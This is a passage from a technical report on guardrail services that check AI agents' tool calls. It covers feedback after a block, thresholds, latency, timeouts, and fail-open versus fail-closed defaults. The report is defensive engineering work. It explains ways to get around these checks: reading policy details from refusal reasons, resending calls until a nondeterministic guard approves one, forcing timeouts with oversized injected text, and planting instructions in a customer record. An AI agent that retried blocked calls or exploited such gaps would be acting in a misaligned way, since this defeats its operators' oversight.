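| Nothing | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

The second and third percentage columns cover only cases where a block occurred. Agents given the reason for a block completed more tasks and had fewer repeated blocks, but the sample is small. The gap between 60.0 and 52.9 percent is five tasks, and Ma and colleagues don't report a significance test for it.

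Sankar and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale, in the customer service tests described earlier. When a call was blocked, the agent received either a bare refusal or the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With the rule and hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. Overall task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could be chance. Four models improved, while the largest did worse. The feedback probably didn't cause that decline. In most of the tasks that the largest model solved only with bare refusals, it was never refused in the feedback version, so it never saw the feedback.

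*ToolSafe* also reports that agents were safer and completed more work when they received the guard's full output instead of just its safety rating. Together, these results make it fairly likely that giving agents a reason reduces pointless retries, but the evidence that it helps them finish more tasks is weaker.

#### Evidence that agents may ignore the reason

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether agents use the content of such feedback. The researchers gave agents a model's prediction of what a proposed action would lead to. When the prediction was only advice, agents working on digital tasks changed their action in 88 to 95 percent of the cases counted, but safety improved in at most 20 percent (the two figures have different denominators). In another experiment, some safety gains persisted even when the researchers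 corrupted the predictions. Being interrupted may therefore help an agent even when the explanation is wrong. The two comparisons of refusals above don't rule this out, because neither included a false reason.

Checking and revising actions can also greatly increase token use. When the system held risky actions back until the agent had revised them, the average digital task used about 850,000 tokens, compared with 135,000 without predictions. Much of that usage comes from generating the predictions, so a simpler guardrail would use fewer tokens.

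How an agent responds to a refusal also depends on its model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested models with a search tool that refused certain unanswerable questions and gave the reason. After these refusals, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7 percent of the time, up from 24.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2 percent of the time, up from 1.4 percent. The test used a search tool rather than a guardrail, but guardrail feedback often reaches the model in the same form, as a tool result. An agent that ignores the feedback still can't run the blocked call, though it could keep trying or tell the user it had succeeded.

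#### What a reason reveals to an attacker

A refusal without a reason reveals less about the policy than one with a reason. If the agent is told that evil.com isn't on the approved list, an attacker who reads that feedback learns to look for a domain that is. Users can often get an agent to repeat the feedback. The risk is smaller when the attacker has planted a note in a customer's file, because that attacker usually can't read the agent's replies.

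Ma and colleagues tested a guardrail against an attacker who knows its rules. They took 95 malicious tool calls and added text with the policy and instructions for the guardrail's model to label each call so that it would pass. The text changed some labels, most often the risk label, but the guardrail blocked all 95 calls. This is encouraging, but the test used a fixed attack on one model. A real attacker could try many versions and learn from each refusal.

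Retries are also a risk because language models don't always give the same verdict. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each, and only 42 percent received the same verdict every time. When they had the model give the verdict directly, the figure was 32 percent. An agent could therefore get a blocked call approved by resending it. One remedy is to store the verdict and reuse it for identical requests, as Cloud APIM does for a period set by the administrator. A small change to the request would still trigger a new check, so the calling system also needs a limit on attempts. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) has such a limit and alerts a person when the agent reaches it.

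A sensible compromise is to tell the model which argument failed and what would make the call acceptable, and to keep scores and full rules in the administrator's log. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Who sets the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the service blocks. Suppose a classifier gives John Doe's email, which should be blocked, a risk score of 0.85 and gives a legitimate email copied to the company's lawyer 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the service blocks the first email and allows the second. With 0.7 it blocks both, and with 0.9 it allows both. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false-block rate. If the legitimate email had the higher score, no threshold would block only John Doe's email.

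Copilot Studio's response format has no dedicated field for a score, so the provider has to apply the threshold before it answers. The customer can adjust the threshold only if the provider offers a setting. Lakera's sample answers contain a label, "l1_confident", instead of a number, so an application can't apply its own numerical threshold to them.

LiteLLM lets both the gateway's operator and application developers influence the decision. In its sample configuration, the operator sets a threshold of 0.8, which the gateway sends to the service with every check. In another example, an application sends its own value of 0.9 with a single request. How these numbers are used depends on the service. If a higher number means fewer blocks, a developer could weaken the check for one application without asking the security team. A company that wants the same standard everywhere needs a service that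 ignores or limits the values applications send.

The best threshold also depends on the tool. A missed attack does more harm when the agent sends an email than when it looks up opening hours, so a company might accept more false blocks for email. The company should repeat its tests whenever the provider updates the classifier, because the new version may give the same call a different score.

### Why a malformed answer counts as no answer

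The calling system should act only on a readable answer that contains a valid decision. If its software runs a tool unless it finds "blockAction: true", then an empty reply, an error page or a misspelled field name would let John Doe's email go out with the hidden copy.

The wrong data type can cause the same problem. Some programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so they treat "false" as true if a service returns it in quotation marks. In a format like Cloud APIM's, where true means "pass", a careless caller would then let through a message that the service had rejected.

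LiteLLM treats a malformed reply as an error, as it does a lost connection. Its error settings then determine whether the request goes ahead, and by default it doesn't. Microsoft has a similar setting for late replies and errors, but its documentation doesn't specifically cover a reply that arrives on time but lacks the "blockAction" field. A provider should test that case before relying on it.

The service itself has this problem when a language model writes the verdict and the service can't read it, as with WildGuard's answers to long inputs. Ma and colleagues' system blocks the call when it can't read its model's output. A service could also return an error and let the customer's settings determine whether the call goes ahead. If it returned "allow" instead, the calling system would log a normal approval, with no sign that the check had failed.

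## How the delay adds up over a task

In the John Doe conversation, Copilot Studio waits for only two verdicts. An agent that makes 20 tool calls waits 20 times, so delays too short to notice individually can add up to a long wait.

### The delay of one check and of a whole task

The delay of one check has three parts:

*d* = *n* + *q* + *s*

Here *n* is the time to open a connection and carry the request and the answer over the network, *q* is the time the request spends queueing behind others at the service, and *s* is the service's computing time. If the calling system makes *k* synchronous checks one after another, they delay the task by the sum:

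*D* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ

Suppose a check takes 60 milliseconds on the network, 40 in the queue and 300 to compute. That is 0.4 seconds per check and 8 seconds over 20 checks.

The number of checks can affect the total delay more than the speed of each one. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents that examines system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. In its developers' own tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the agent took 60 seconds per task on average without the guard and 108 seconds with it. The guard made 7.8 language model calls per task, so each added about 6 seconds if these calls account for all the extra time. AgentSentinel, an earlier guard in the same tests, made 63.7 model calls per task. On the same assumption, each added only about 3.4 seconds, but together they increased the task time by 356 percent, to about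 four and a half minutes.

A block adds more delay if the agent then has to plan again. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* tested a guardrail that returns feedback to the agent and found that average step time rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds. The added time includes both the guardrail's work and any replanning. The largest increase was 24.17 seconds, and increases of that size usually occurred when the conversation was long and the agent had used up its permitted attempts. Estimating delay only from the number of checks would therefore give too low a figure for an agent that the service often blocks.

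### Why slow checks matter more in long tasks

By definition, 5 percent of checks take longer than the P95 latency. *Tail Scale* (2026), an essay on slow responses in large systems, gives the chance that at least one of *N* calls is slow as 1 − (1 − *w*)^*N*, where *w* is the chance that each call is slow. A task with 20 checks therefore has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one takes longer than the P95.

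| Checks in the task | At least one slower than P95 | At least one slower than P99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

An agent's checks usually run one after another, so every slow check adds to the total delay, whereas requests sent at the same time delay the client only by the slowest one. Suppose a check normally takes 0.2 seconds but takes 2 seconds in 5 percent of cases. A task with 20 checks waits 4 seconds if all of them are fast, which happens 36 percent of the time. One slow check raises the wait to 5.8 seconds, and two raise it to 7.6 seconds. About a quarter of tasks have two or more slow checks.

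The formula assumes that slow checks are independent, but they often aren't. An overloaded service is slow for everyone for a while, and a long conversation makes every later check in the same task slower. Slow checks are then concentrated in fewer tasks, each with several of them. The average delay per task stays the same, but the longest delays get longer.

A customer therefore needs the P95 or P99 from its own traffic as well as an average. Some gateways, such as AISIX, which API7's *Guardrail Behavior* documents, record how long each guardrail takes, so an administrator can calculate the percentiles for each one. With Copilot Studio's one-second limit and a provider whose P99 is exactly one second, 18 percent of tasks with 20 checks would have at least one check that missed the limit.

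### What a slower, fuller verdict buys

Some guard models spend extra time writing more than "safe" or "unsafe". The one in *SAFETY SENTRY*, which researchers at ShanghaiTech University trained from a small open model, chooses between three verdicts:

- **Execute** is for actions with limited consequences, such as reading a record or updating a single ticket.
- **Ask** is for actions that may be legitimate but need a person's confirmation, such as a payment with no amount or a request for a file when two files have the same name.
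- **Refuse** is for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intended, such as sending internal data to an unauthorised recipient.

John Doe's email would probably fall under "refuse" because of the hidden copy. Without the copy, it would fall under "ask" if the company had two customers named John Doe.

The researchers collected examples by running agents on real office applications, including team chat, file sharing and medical records, and added cases from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step. The researchers decided the label where the two differed, and checked the whole test set themselves.

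The guard's verdict was correct on 91.0 percent of 1,436 test steps, compared with 72.7 percent for the best general model, Claude Opus 4.7. Part of this gap exists because the guard had trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules, while the general models had only a prompt. In a smaller test, with only 198 steps from an email application that the researchers had left out of training, the guard scored 85.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8 percent.

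The researchers also timed the guard on 277 steps from 50 test cases. They ran both guards on an Nvidia A40 chip:

| Model | Time per step | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the main agent | 3.75 s | Not reported |
| The three-verdict guard | 1.57 s | 78 tokens |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | 3 tokens |

The average case had about 5.5 steps, so the guard would add 8.7 seconds to about 21 seconds of the agent's own work. Llama Guard would add 0.8 seconds. The paper describes the difference as "a fraction of a second", but it is 1.42 seconds per step. The paper gives no percentiles, so the slowest checks could take much longer.

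The guard uses the extra time to write a reason for its verdict and, when the verdict is "ask", a question for the user. Given only "unsafe" from Llama Guard, a person would have to read through the agent's work to find the problem. It is less clear that the extra time improves accuracy, because the accuracy comparison leaves out Llama Guard. The guard's underlying model scored only 52.0 percent before training, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the training examples.

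A calling system might not have to wait for all 78 tokens. The guard outputs its reason after the verdict, so the system could run the tool as soon as it receives "execute". The time saved would depend on whether the guard also outputs reasoning before the verdict, and the paper is inconsistent on that point.

Waiting for a person to confirm a step also adds delay. On the main test, the guard asked for confirmation in 5.1 percent of the steps it should have let through. If a person takes 30 seconds to answer, these needless questions add an average of 1.5 seconds to each harmless step, about as much as the guard's own computing time. On the unfamiliar email application, the guard asked in 16.5 percent of such steps, which would add an average of about 5 seconds to each.

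### Running an input check beside the model call

A check on the user's message doesn't have to finish before the model starts. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes a "during_call" mode, in which the gateway runs the check and the model call at the same time but holds the model's response until the check is complete. Suppose the check takes 0.4 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds:

| Time | Check before the model call | Check beside the model call |
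|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The check starts | The check and the model call start |
| 0.4 s | The verdict is "allow" and the model call starts | The verdict is "allow" and the model continues |
| 2.0 s | The model is still working | The gateway releases the response |
| 2.4 s | The gateway releases the response | |

Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, documentation for another guardrail library, gives the total time as the sum of the check and the model call if the check runs first, and the longer of the two if they run together. A check that runs alongside a longer model call therefore adds almost no delay. With a 3-second check and a 2-second model call, the total would be 5 seconds if the check ran first and 3 seconds if they ran together.

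Running the check at the same time as the model call is safe only if nothing harmful can happen before the check finishes. The model's provider receives the message straight away, so this arrangement doesn't suit a check meant to keep social security numbers inside the company. The service can't remove the number in time either. Fiddler, whose guardrail works with LiteLLM, states that its checks in this mode can only accept or reject a message, not redact it. A blocked message may also cost money, because the model has already started processing it.

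The calling system must hold back the model's tool calls as well as its text. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, runs input checks alongside the agent. The SDK's guide, *Guardrails*, warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the input fails a check. For example, if a user's message contains an attack, the check takes 3 seconds and the agent sends an email after 2, the email goes out one second before the check can stop it. Developers can prevent this by setting "runInParallel" to false, which makes the agent wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that setting when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running the check in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

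### Tool calls that have to wait

Any tool call with lasting effects, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file, has to wait for the guardrail's verdict. If the email tool runs first and the verdict arrives half a second later, it is too late to stop the message.

The check can't start before the model has finished writing the call's arguments, so its full delay falls on the agent's step.

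OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. The Agents SDK has separate tool guardrails for this, which run before and after each call to a function the developer has defined. They don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files, so a developer who relies on them alone leaves some of the riskiest actions unchecked.

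Software can still do harmless preparation during the wait, such as converting an attachment or saving the email as a draft. It could also run a customer lookup while the guardrail checks it, and withhold the result from the model until the verdict arrives. But read-only calls are not always harmless. A request for a web page can include a customer's account number in the address, which reveals the number to the site's owner.

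### Making each check shorter

Many customers want several detectors on the same content, such as one for prompt injection and another for personal data. If three detectors take 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, running them in sequence takes 1 second, while running them in parallel takes 0.6. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* describes a gateway feature that runs detectors in parallel and cancels the rest as soon as one blocks the request or fails. The administrator has to list all the detectors in one group, because Traefik runs separately configured ones in sequence. *GuardianAgentBench* runs three checks in parallel before each tool step, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

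Detectors that run in parallel have to be independent of one another. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of errors when one detector rewrites the input while others are running. For example, one detector might mask a social security number while another forwards the original text. Running detectors in parallel also makes a slow result more likely, because the calling system waits for the slowest. With three detectors whose response times are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its P95 is 14 percent per check.

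Caching earlier verdicts avoids calling the service again for an identical request, and also guards against repeated attempts. Cloud APIM recognises identical requests by a fingerprint of the messages and stores up to 5,000 verdicts. This saves little time for an agent that sends its whole history, because each step adds a message and changes the fingerprint. Reusing a verdict is safe only if nothing outside the fingerprint could change it. For example, if an administrator adds evil.com to a list of forbidden domains, the cache can still return an old "allow" until the entry expires.

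Reusing a connection saves network time, because a new secure connection usually needs two round trips to the service before the request can be sent. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, reuse saves 100 milliseconds per check, or about 2 seconds over 20 checks. However, if an agent goes a long time between checks, the other side may close the idle connection. According to LiteLLM, a check sent on such a connection can be lost, so the calling system has to be able to resend it on a new one.

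The service can also run closer to the agent. Traefik recommends the same region or even the same cluster (a group of connected servers). This could save most of the 50 milliseconds per trip, which helps with a fast rule engine but is hardly noticeable with a guard that computes for 1.57 seconds. A company that hosts the service itself also needs enough computing capacity, or requests will wait in a queue and lose the time saved on the network.

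### Checking fewer calls

The calling system can also skip checks on tool calls that change nothing. Suppose a task has 15 lookups and 5 changes, and each check takes 0.4 seconds. Checking only the changes reduces the total delay from 8 seconds to 2. It also reduces the chance that at least one check is slower than the P95 from 64 percent to 23 percent.

Skipping checks for harmless tools is safe only if the list of those tools is correct, and a lookup that sends data to an outside site doesn't belong on it. Skipped checks can also leave gaps in the service's history. In John Doe's case, if the check before the lookup were skipped, the service would have no record of whose address the agent had asked for.

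A more selective design runs quick checks on every action and calls a slow model only for unclear cases. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that first applies quick tests to a record of where the data in each call came from, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per task. A language model then judges the remaining cases, taking 1.2 seconds per call. In the system's own benchmark, an average task had two actions, so using the model for both would add 2.4 seconds. The system used it for only 3.1 percent of actions, which reduced the average delay to 0.073 seconds.

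Most tasks would wait less than 10 milliseconds and about one in 16 would wait more than a second, so almost none would wait 0.073 seconds. The saving also depends on the quick tests sending every doubtful call to the model, because the model never checks a call that they wrongly approve. *AgentBouncer* suggests reducing its own delay in a similar way, by adding more resources to the lists of those the guard always allows or always forbids.

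An administrator can remove the wait completely by having the guardrail service check traffic after the model call has finished, as in LiteLLM's "logging_only" mode. The service can't block anything in this mode, so it is better suited to trying out a new rule than to preventing harmful actions.

### Streamed answers

Chat applications usually *stream* a model's answer, showing each word as the model produces it. This conflicts with checking the answer, because the service can't check text that the model hasn't written yet. The gateway can hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, release it in checked portions, or show it before the check finishes.

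Suppose the model starts writing after 0.5 seconds and produces 50 tokens per second, the answer has 500 tokens, and each check takes 0.4 seconds:

| Method | First words appear | Last words appear | Can the check keep harmful text from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show text at once | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | No |
| Check portions of 100 tokens | 2.9 s | 10.9 s | Yes, if the service recognises it within the text it has received |
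| Check the whole answer | 10.9 s | 10.9 s | Yes |

All three methods finish at almost the same time, but when the guardrail checks the whole answer at once, the user looks at an empty screen for nearly 11 seconds. Traefik uses this method whenever an administrator turns on response checks. API7's gateway holds back either the full answer or successive portions, depending on the guardrail. By default, it rejects any answer that exceeds the storage limit of 262,144 bytes. An administrator can have it release such answers instead, but then the user may receive text that the gateway has not fully checked.

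Checking portions separately can miss a problem split between them, such as an account number with half its digits in each. One remedy is to send all the text so far with each check. NeuralTrust offers this for LiteLLM, although its recommended setup holds the answer until inspection is complete. Sending the accumulated text increases the total tokens in the same way as sending an agent's whole history. For the five portions in this example, the service would read 1,500 tokens instead of 500.

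OpenAI's *Examples*, a collection of sample programs for its guardrails library, labels the two extremes "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)". An application that shows text immediately can delete it if the guardrail later flags it, but the user may already have read or copied it. That may be acceptable when the answer is off topic, but not when it contains another customer's bank details.

For an agent, this choice mainly affects the final answer. Nobody is waiting to read the earlier tool calls, and the software can't run a call until the model has finished writing it. The calling system can therefore stream the answer in checked portions and still hold every risky tool call for a full verdict.

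LiteLLM also lets an administrator limit a guardrail to requests that don't use streaming, so the guardrail doesn't delay streamed responses. But the application controls whether streaming is used, so it could bypass the check by requesting a streamed response.

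## Timeouts, retries and what happens when no verdict arrives

When a check produces no verdict, a preset rule determines whether the calling system runs the tool unchecked (fail open) or blocks it (fail closed). Products differ in their default rule and in which failures it covers.

### What can go wrong

When Copilot Studio asks a guardrail service about John Doe's email, the check can fail in five ways:

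- Copilot Studio can't connect, for example because the service is down.
- The answer is late. It may even be "block", but it arrives after Copilot Studio has stopped waiting.
- The service returns an error status, a three-digit code in place of a verdict. Code 401 means that it didn't accept the caller's credentials, 500 that something inside it broke, and 503 that it is temporarily unavailable.
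- An answer arrives on time, but Copilot Studio can't read it.
- The service refuses the check because the customer has sent too many in a short time. This is a *rate limit*, and its usual code is 429.

An overloaded service often recovers within minutes, but a wrong credential makes every check fail until someone corrects it. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, a 2026 playbook for financial firms that use Copilot Studio, describes how a mistake in the federated credential causes the provider to answer every request with 401, which Copilot Studio treats as a failed check. If the customer has chosen to fail open, the agents keep working without checks and users notice nothing. Copilot Studio tests the credential when an administrator saves the settings, so the danger comes mainly from later changes.

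Rate limits are most likely to take effect when many agents are busy at once. Someone who can start many conversations with an agent could also use up the customer's allowance on purpose, then try an attack while the service is refusing checks.

### What products do by default

The table below includes three products that are new to this comparison. Acteon is a gateway that carries out actions, such as sending a message, and can have a language model check them first (Penserai, *LLM Guardrails*). Model Armor is Google's guardrail service, which Google's model platform can call (Google Cloud, *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). Claude Code can send each proposed tool call to a web address through a hook (Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code hooks).

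| Product | Time limit | Default when no verdict arrives | Can the customer change the default? | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | 1,000 ms | Runs the tool | Yes | February–July 2026 |
| Portkey | 3,000 ms, adjustable | Counts a late check as passed | No setting described | July 2026 |
| Grafana | 5,000 ms, adjustable | Lets the model call proceed | Yes | July 2026 |
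| Claude Code | 600 s before a tool call, adjustable | Continues | Yes, from version 2.1.295 | Late 2026 |
| Model Armor | Not stated | Skips the check and continues | No setting described | October 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Adjustable, 5 s in an example | Blocks | Yes, with two settings | Late 2026 |
| Cloud APIM's webhook for the Otoroshi gateway | Not stated | Denies the message on any status except 200 | No setting described | Undated |
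| Acteon | Not stated | Blocks (versions up to 0.1.x allowed) | Yes | Undated |

Five of the eight fail open by default. Claude Code's long time limit is also a problem, because a service that accepts a request and then hangs could delay a tool call for ten minutes before Claude Code runs it anyway. Anthropic's example sets the limit to 30 seconds.

The documentation often covers only some failures, so customers have to test the others themselves. Portkey specifies what happens after a late answer but not after an error status, and Cloud APIM does the reverse. Cloud APIM also doesn't specify whether its cache stores a denial caused by an error. If the cache does store it, one brief fault would make the gateway refuse an identical message for a minute under the sample configuration.

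Google Cloud handles a missing verdict differently depending on the cause. Its platform skips the check if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region that handles the request. A company that moves its traffic to a region without Model Armor could lose the check without any outage. In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota problems as errors. If Model Armor is available in the region but the customer's template (the saved set of filters) isn't, the request fails.

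### What Copilot Studio does now

Microsoft has described in different ways what Copilot Studio does when no verdict arrives. Microsoft wrote in its September 2025 announcement that the agent assumes approval if no answer arrives within a second. Its developer documentation still tells providers that a late answer counts as "allow" and mentions no alternative.

Microsoft's setup guide for Copilot Studio has a "Set error behavior" option, which covers both late answers and errors. By default, Copilot Studio fails open ("Allow the agent to respond"), but an administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. Pangea's guide to CrowdStrike's service describes the same two choices. The developer documentation probably describes only the default.

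The setup guide is still unclear, because a note below the option repeats that the tool runs after one second without an answer, with no exception for customers who chose to block. To check, an administrator can connect a test service that waits two seconds before it answers, choose "Block the query", ask a test agent to use a tool and see whether the tool runs.

According to Pangea, the agent stops and notifies the user if the customer has chosen to block. None of these guides describes a separate message for an outage, so a user may conclude that the email broke a rule.

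The provider can't tell which option a customer has chosen, because Copilot Studio's request doesn't include it. A provider that wants to stop doubtful calls therefore can't rely on a timeout to block them. It could instead return "block" at, say, 800 milliseconds if its model hasn't finished, which leaves 200 milliseconds for the network. Customers who chose to fail open might object. The reason field should state that the service ran out of time, so that anyone reading the log can distinguish these blocks from ordinary ones.

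### LiteLLM's two settings

LiteLLM has separate settings for a service it can't reach and for errors in general. The first, "unreachable_fallback", applies to network errors, timeouts and statuses 502, 503 and 504, which usually come from a proxy or load balancer in front of the service. The second, "fail_on_error", applies to any error at all. Both block by default. The table shows what happens to a request when an administrator changes one of them:

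| Failure | Both at default | "unreachable_fallback" set to fail open | "fail_on_error" set to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection or a late answer | Blocked | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Status 502, 503 or 504 | Blocked | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Other error status, such as 401, 429 or 500 | Blocked | Blocked | Proceeds |
| Unreadable answer | Blocked | Blocked | Proceeds |
| Valid "BLOCKED" verdict | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

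The middle option suits a company that wants its agents to keep working through an outage but doesn't want a configuration mistake to disable the check. If someone enters the wrong API key, LiteLLM blocks every request, and users will probably complain within minutes. With "fail_on_error" set to false, the same mistake could go unnoticed for weeks. LiteLLM describes that setting as a complete bypass on failure and recommends it only where availability matters more than security.

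The settings also apply to checks on the model's response. If such a check fails and LiteLLM fails closed, it returns an error and discards the answer the model has already produced. If LiteLLM fails open, the application receives the answer unchecked, including any tool calls.

### Which failures to retry

Before it applies either setting, LiteLLM can send the check again. It makes no retries by default and allows up to five. It retries only if it had already connected to the service and then either got no answer in time or lost the connection. It doesn't retry in these cases:

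- The service refused the connection or didn't accept it in time. LiteLLM reasons that such a service rarely recovers quickly enough to help the same request.
- The service returned an error status. After a 429, an immediate retry would also add to the load that caused the refusal.
- The service returned "BLOCKED", which is a valid verdict.

Resending a check is much safer than resending a tool call. If LiteLLM repeats the check on the email to John Doe, the worst result is usually a wasted request, but John may get two emails if an application repeats the email call after losing the tool's reply.

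Each retry gets the full timeout again, so the longest wait for one check is

*W* = *T* × (*r* + 1)

where *T* is the timeout and *r* is the number of retries. In LiteLLM's example, with a timeout of 5 seconds and one retry, a check can take 10 seconds to fail. With five retries it can take 30. An administrator who wants a check to fail within 3 seconds and allows one retry has to set the timeout to 1.5 seconds. A service that regularly needs 2 seconds would then fail twice in a row, so the retry would only make matters worse.

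Retries in different layers multiply. If LiteLLM tries each check twice and the application sends a failed model request up to three times, one step could send six checks to a service that is already failing and spend 30 seconds waiting.

### How many tasks meet a failure

The earlier formula for slow checks also applies to checks that return no verdict. If 99.9 percent of checks return a verdict and failures are independent, about 2 percent of 20-check tasks (1 − 0.999^20) will have at least one failed check. Those tasks stop partway if the system fails closed and contain at least one unchecked step if it fails open.

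To keep the share of affected tasks at 0.1 percent, the service would have to answer 99.995 percent of checks. One retry could reach that rate in theory, because two independent attempts would both fail only once in a million checks.

The 99.9 percent figure is an assumption. The setup guides for Copilot Studio, LiteLLM, Portkey and Grafana give no actual or guaranteed figure for the share of checks that go unanswered. Customers have to look for a guarantee in the provider's contract and measure the actual share themselves.

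Even a contractual promise may not cover response time, because providers often promise *uptime*, the share of time that a service is available. A service that answers every request in 1.2 seconds could have perfect uptime by the provider's count, yet Copilot Studio would never receive a verdict in time. A more useful commitment would cover the share of checks answered within the caller's time limit, measured at a stated request length and load.

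#### Outages put the failures together

Real failures are rarely independent. When a service goes down, it goes down for every check at the same time. An uptime of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Suppose a company runs 10,000 short tasks a month, evenly spread, with 20 checks each, and its system fails open. The same average failure rate can affect its tasks in two very different ways:

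| | Scattered failures | One 43-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks without a verdict | 200 | About 200 |
| Tasks affected | 198 | About 10 |
| Unchecked steps in an affected task | Usually 1 | Usually all 20 |

The outage affects far fewer tasks, but it leaves most of them with no protection. An attack with several steps, such as finding a confidential file and then emailing it, would go unchecked at every step. If the outage comes at the busiest time of day, it affects more tasks than the table shows.

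In a system that fails closed, the same outage stops every agent for 43 minutes. Retries don't help, because the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

During an outage, a system that fails open is slower as well as unprotected. With Portkey's default timeout, each check waits 3 seconds and then passes, so a task with 20 checks takes an extra minute. A system that fails closed stops when the first check times out.

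Attackers can also make a check time out. Penserai lists oversized prompts and injected text that triggers a long chain of reasoning as ways to do this. In John Doe's case, an attacker who can write to his customer record could add several pages of text. Copilot Studio would include the record in its next request, and a slow guard model might not finish within a second. If the system fails open, the email would go out with the hidden copy. If it fails closed, the company would keep its data, but the attacker could still stop the agent from working.

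### How to set a timeout

A timeout should be based on measured times for the full round trip, because one that is too short turns slow checks into failed ones. If a system fails open and its timeout equals the service's P99 latency, it lets 1 percent of requests through unchecked.

An engineer could choose a limit as follows:

1. Run the service for a while with a very long limit, such as 30 seconds, and record every response time. With a short limit, the slowest times would be missing from the data.
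2. Decide what share of tasks may contain a check without a verdict.
3. Convert that share into a percentile for single checks, using the formula above.
4. Set the limit at that percentile, then work out how long a task would wait if the service stopped answering.

Suppose the measured P99 is 0.8 seconds, the P99.9 is 1.6 seconds and the P99.99 is 3 seconds. For tasks with 20 checks whose response times are independent, the choices are:

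| Timeout | Checks without a verdict | Tasks with at least one | Extra wait per task in an outage, failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 1% | 18% | 16 s |
| 1.6 s | 0.1% | 2% | 32 s |
| 3 s | 0.01% | 0.2% | 60 s |

A longer time limit is a drawback mainly during an outage. In normal operation, doubling it from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds affects only the slowest 1 percent of checks and adds at most 0.008 seconds to the average check.

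Only one in 10,000 checks is expected to exceed the P99.99, so estimating it reliably takes several hundred thousand checks. The engineer should also measure long conversations separately, because if they make up a small part of the traffic, a time limit that works well overall could still fail on most of them.

With the response times above, between 0.1 and 1 percent of checks would exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit. Customers can't adjust the limit, so they can only choose a faster service or change what happens after a failure.

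### Later checks may not make up for a skipped one

If a system that uses Lakera fails open, the next check won't catch what the skipped one missed. The calling system often sends the earlier conversation again, but Lakera raises detections only on the latest interaction.

This design implies, although Lakera doesn't say so, that later checks won't flag an instruction missed because of a timeout. Suppose an agent reads John Doe's record, which contains a planted instruction, but the check on that tool result times out and the application continues. The application's next request to Lakera includes the record as history, and Lakera doesn't flag the instruction because it is no longer in the latest interaction. Lakera could still block the email that the instruction leads to, but it can no longer keep the instruction from reaching the model.

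The application could make up for this by marking the step as unchecked and resubmitting it as the latest interaction before the agent's next risky action. This only works for content that the agent has read. If the agent has already sent an email, a later check can flag it but can't stop it.

### When to fail open and when to fail closed

Penserai changed Acteon's default from failing open to failing closed because an operator who turns on a safety check would expect an action to stop if the check can't run. It still recommends failing open when missing an action would be worse than letting one through unchecked. Its example is an advisory check on internal traffic that shouldn't stall whenever another company's model is unavailable. Penserai asks operators who choose to fail open to write the reason in the configuration file, so that later administrators know the choice was deliberate.

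Microsoft doesn't explain why Copilot Studio fails open, but a likely reason is that one provider's outage would otherwise stop every customer agent that depends on it. Failing open is easier to justify when other protections remain, such as Copilot Studio's built-in defences against prompt injection.

The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. For each check that gets no verdict, failing open costs on average

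*p* × *c* × *L*

where *p* is the share of calls that are malicious, *c* is the share of those that the service would have caught, and *L* is the loss from one such call. Failing closed costs roughly *s*, the cost of stopping one harmless call.

Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is malicious, the service catches 90 percent of malicious calls, and it costs $2 for an employee to finish a task that the agent couldn't. If a malicious email causes a loss of $50,000, failing open costs an average of $4.50 per unchecked email. That is more than $2, so the email tool should fail closed. If a malicious search for opening hours causes a loss of $100, failing open costs less than one cent on average, so the search can go ahead. However, *p*, the probability that a call is malicious, may be far higher when the check is down than at other times, because attackers can cause failures. This is a reason to fail closed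 in doubtful cases.

This favours a separate choice for each type of action, but not every product allows one:

- Claude Code comes closest. Developers attach each hook to named tools and set its failure behaviour separately, so a failed check could block shell commands but let the agent read files.
- Copilot Studio has one setting for each environment. A company could put agents that send email in an environment that blocks and agents that only look things up in one that allows.
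- In Acteon, the setting belongs to the guardrail as a whole, so it covers every action that the guardrail checks.

The playbook for financial firms requires Copilot Studio to block on failure for agents that a team shares and for agents that serve customers or do regulated work, but not for personal agents.

A calling system that controls its own tools could instead hold the email as a draft until the service recovers, or ask the user to confirm the recipients. Either is usually better than ending a task halfway, but a user who has to confirm every action during a long outage may stop reading the requests.

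### Circuit breakers and second providers

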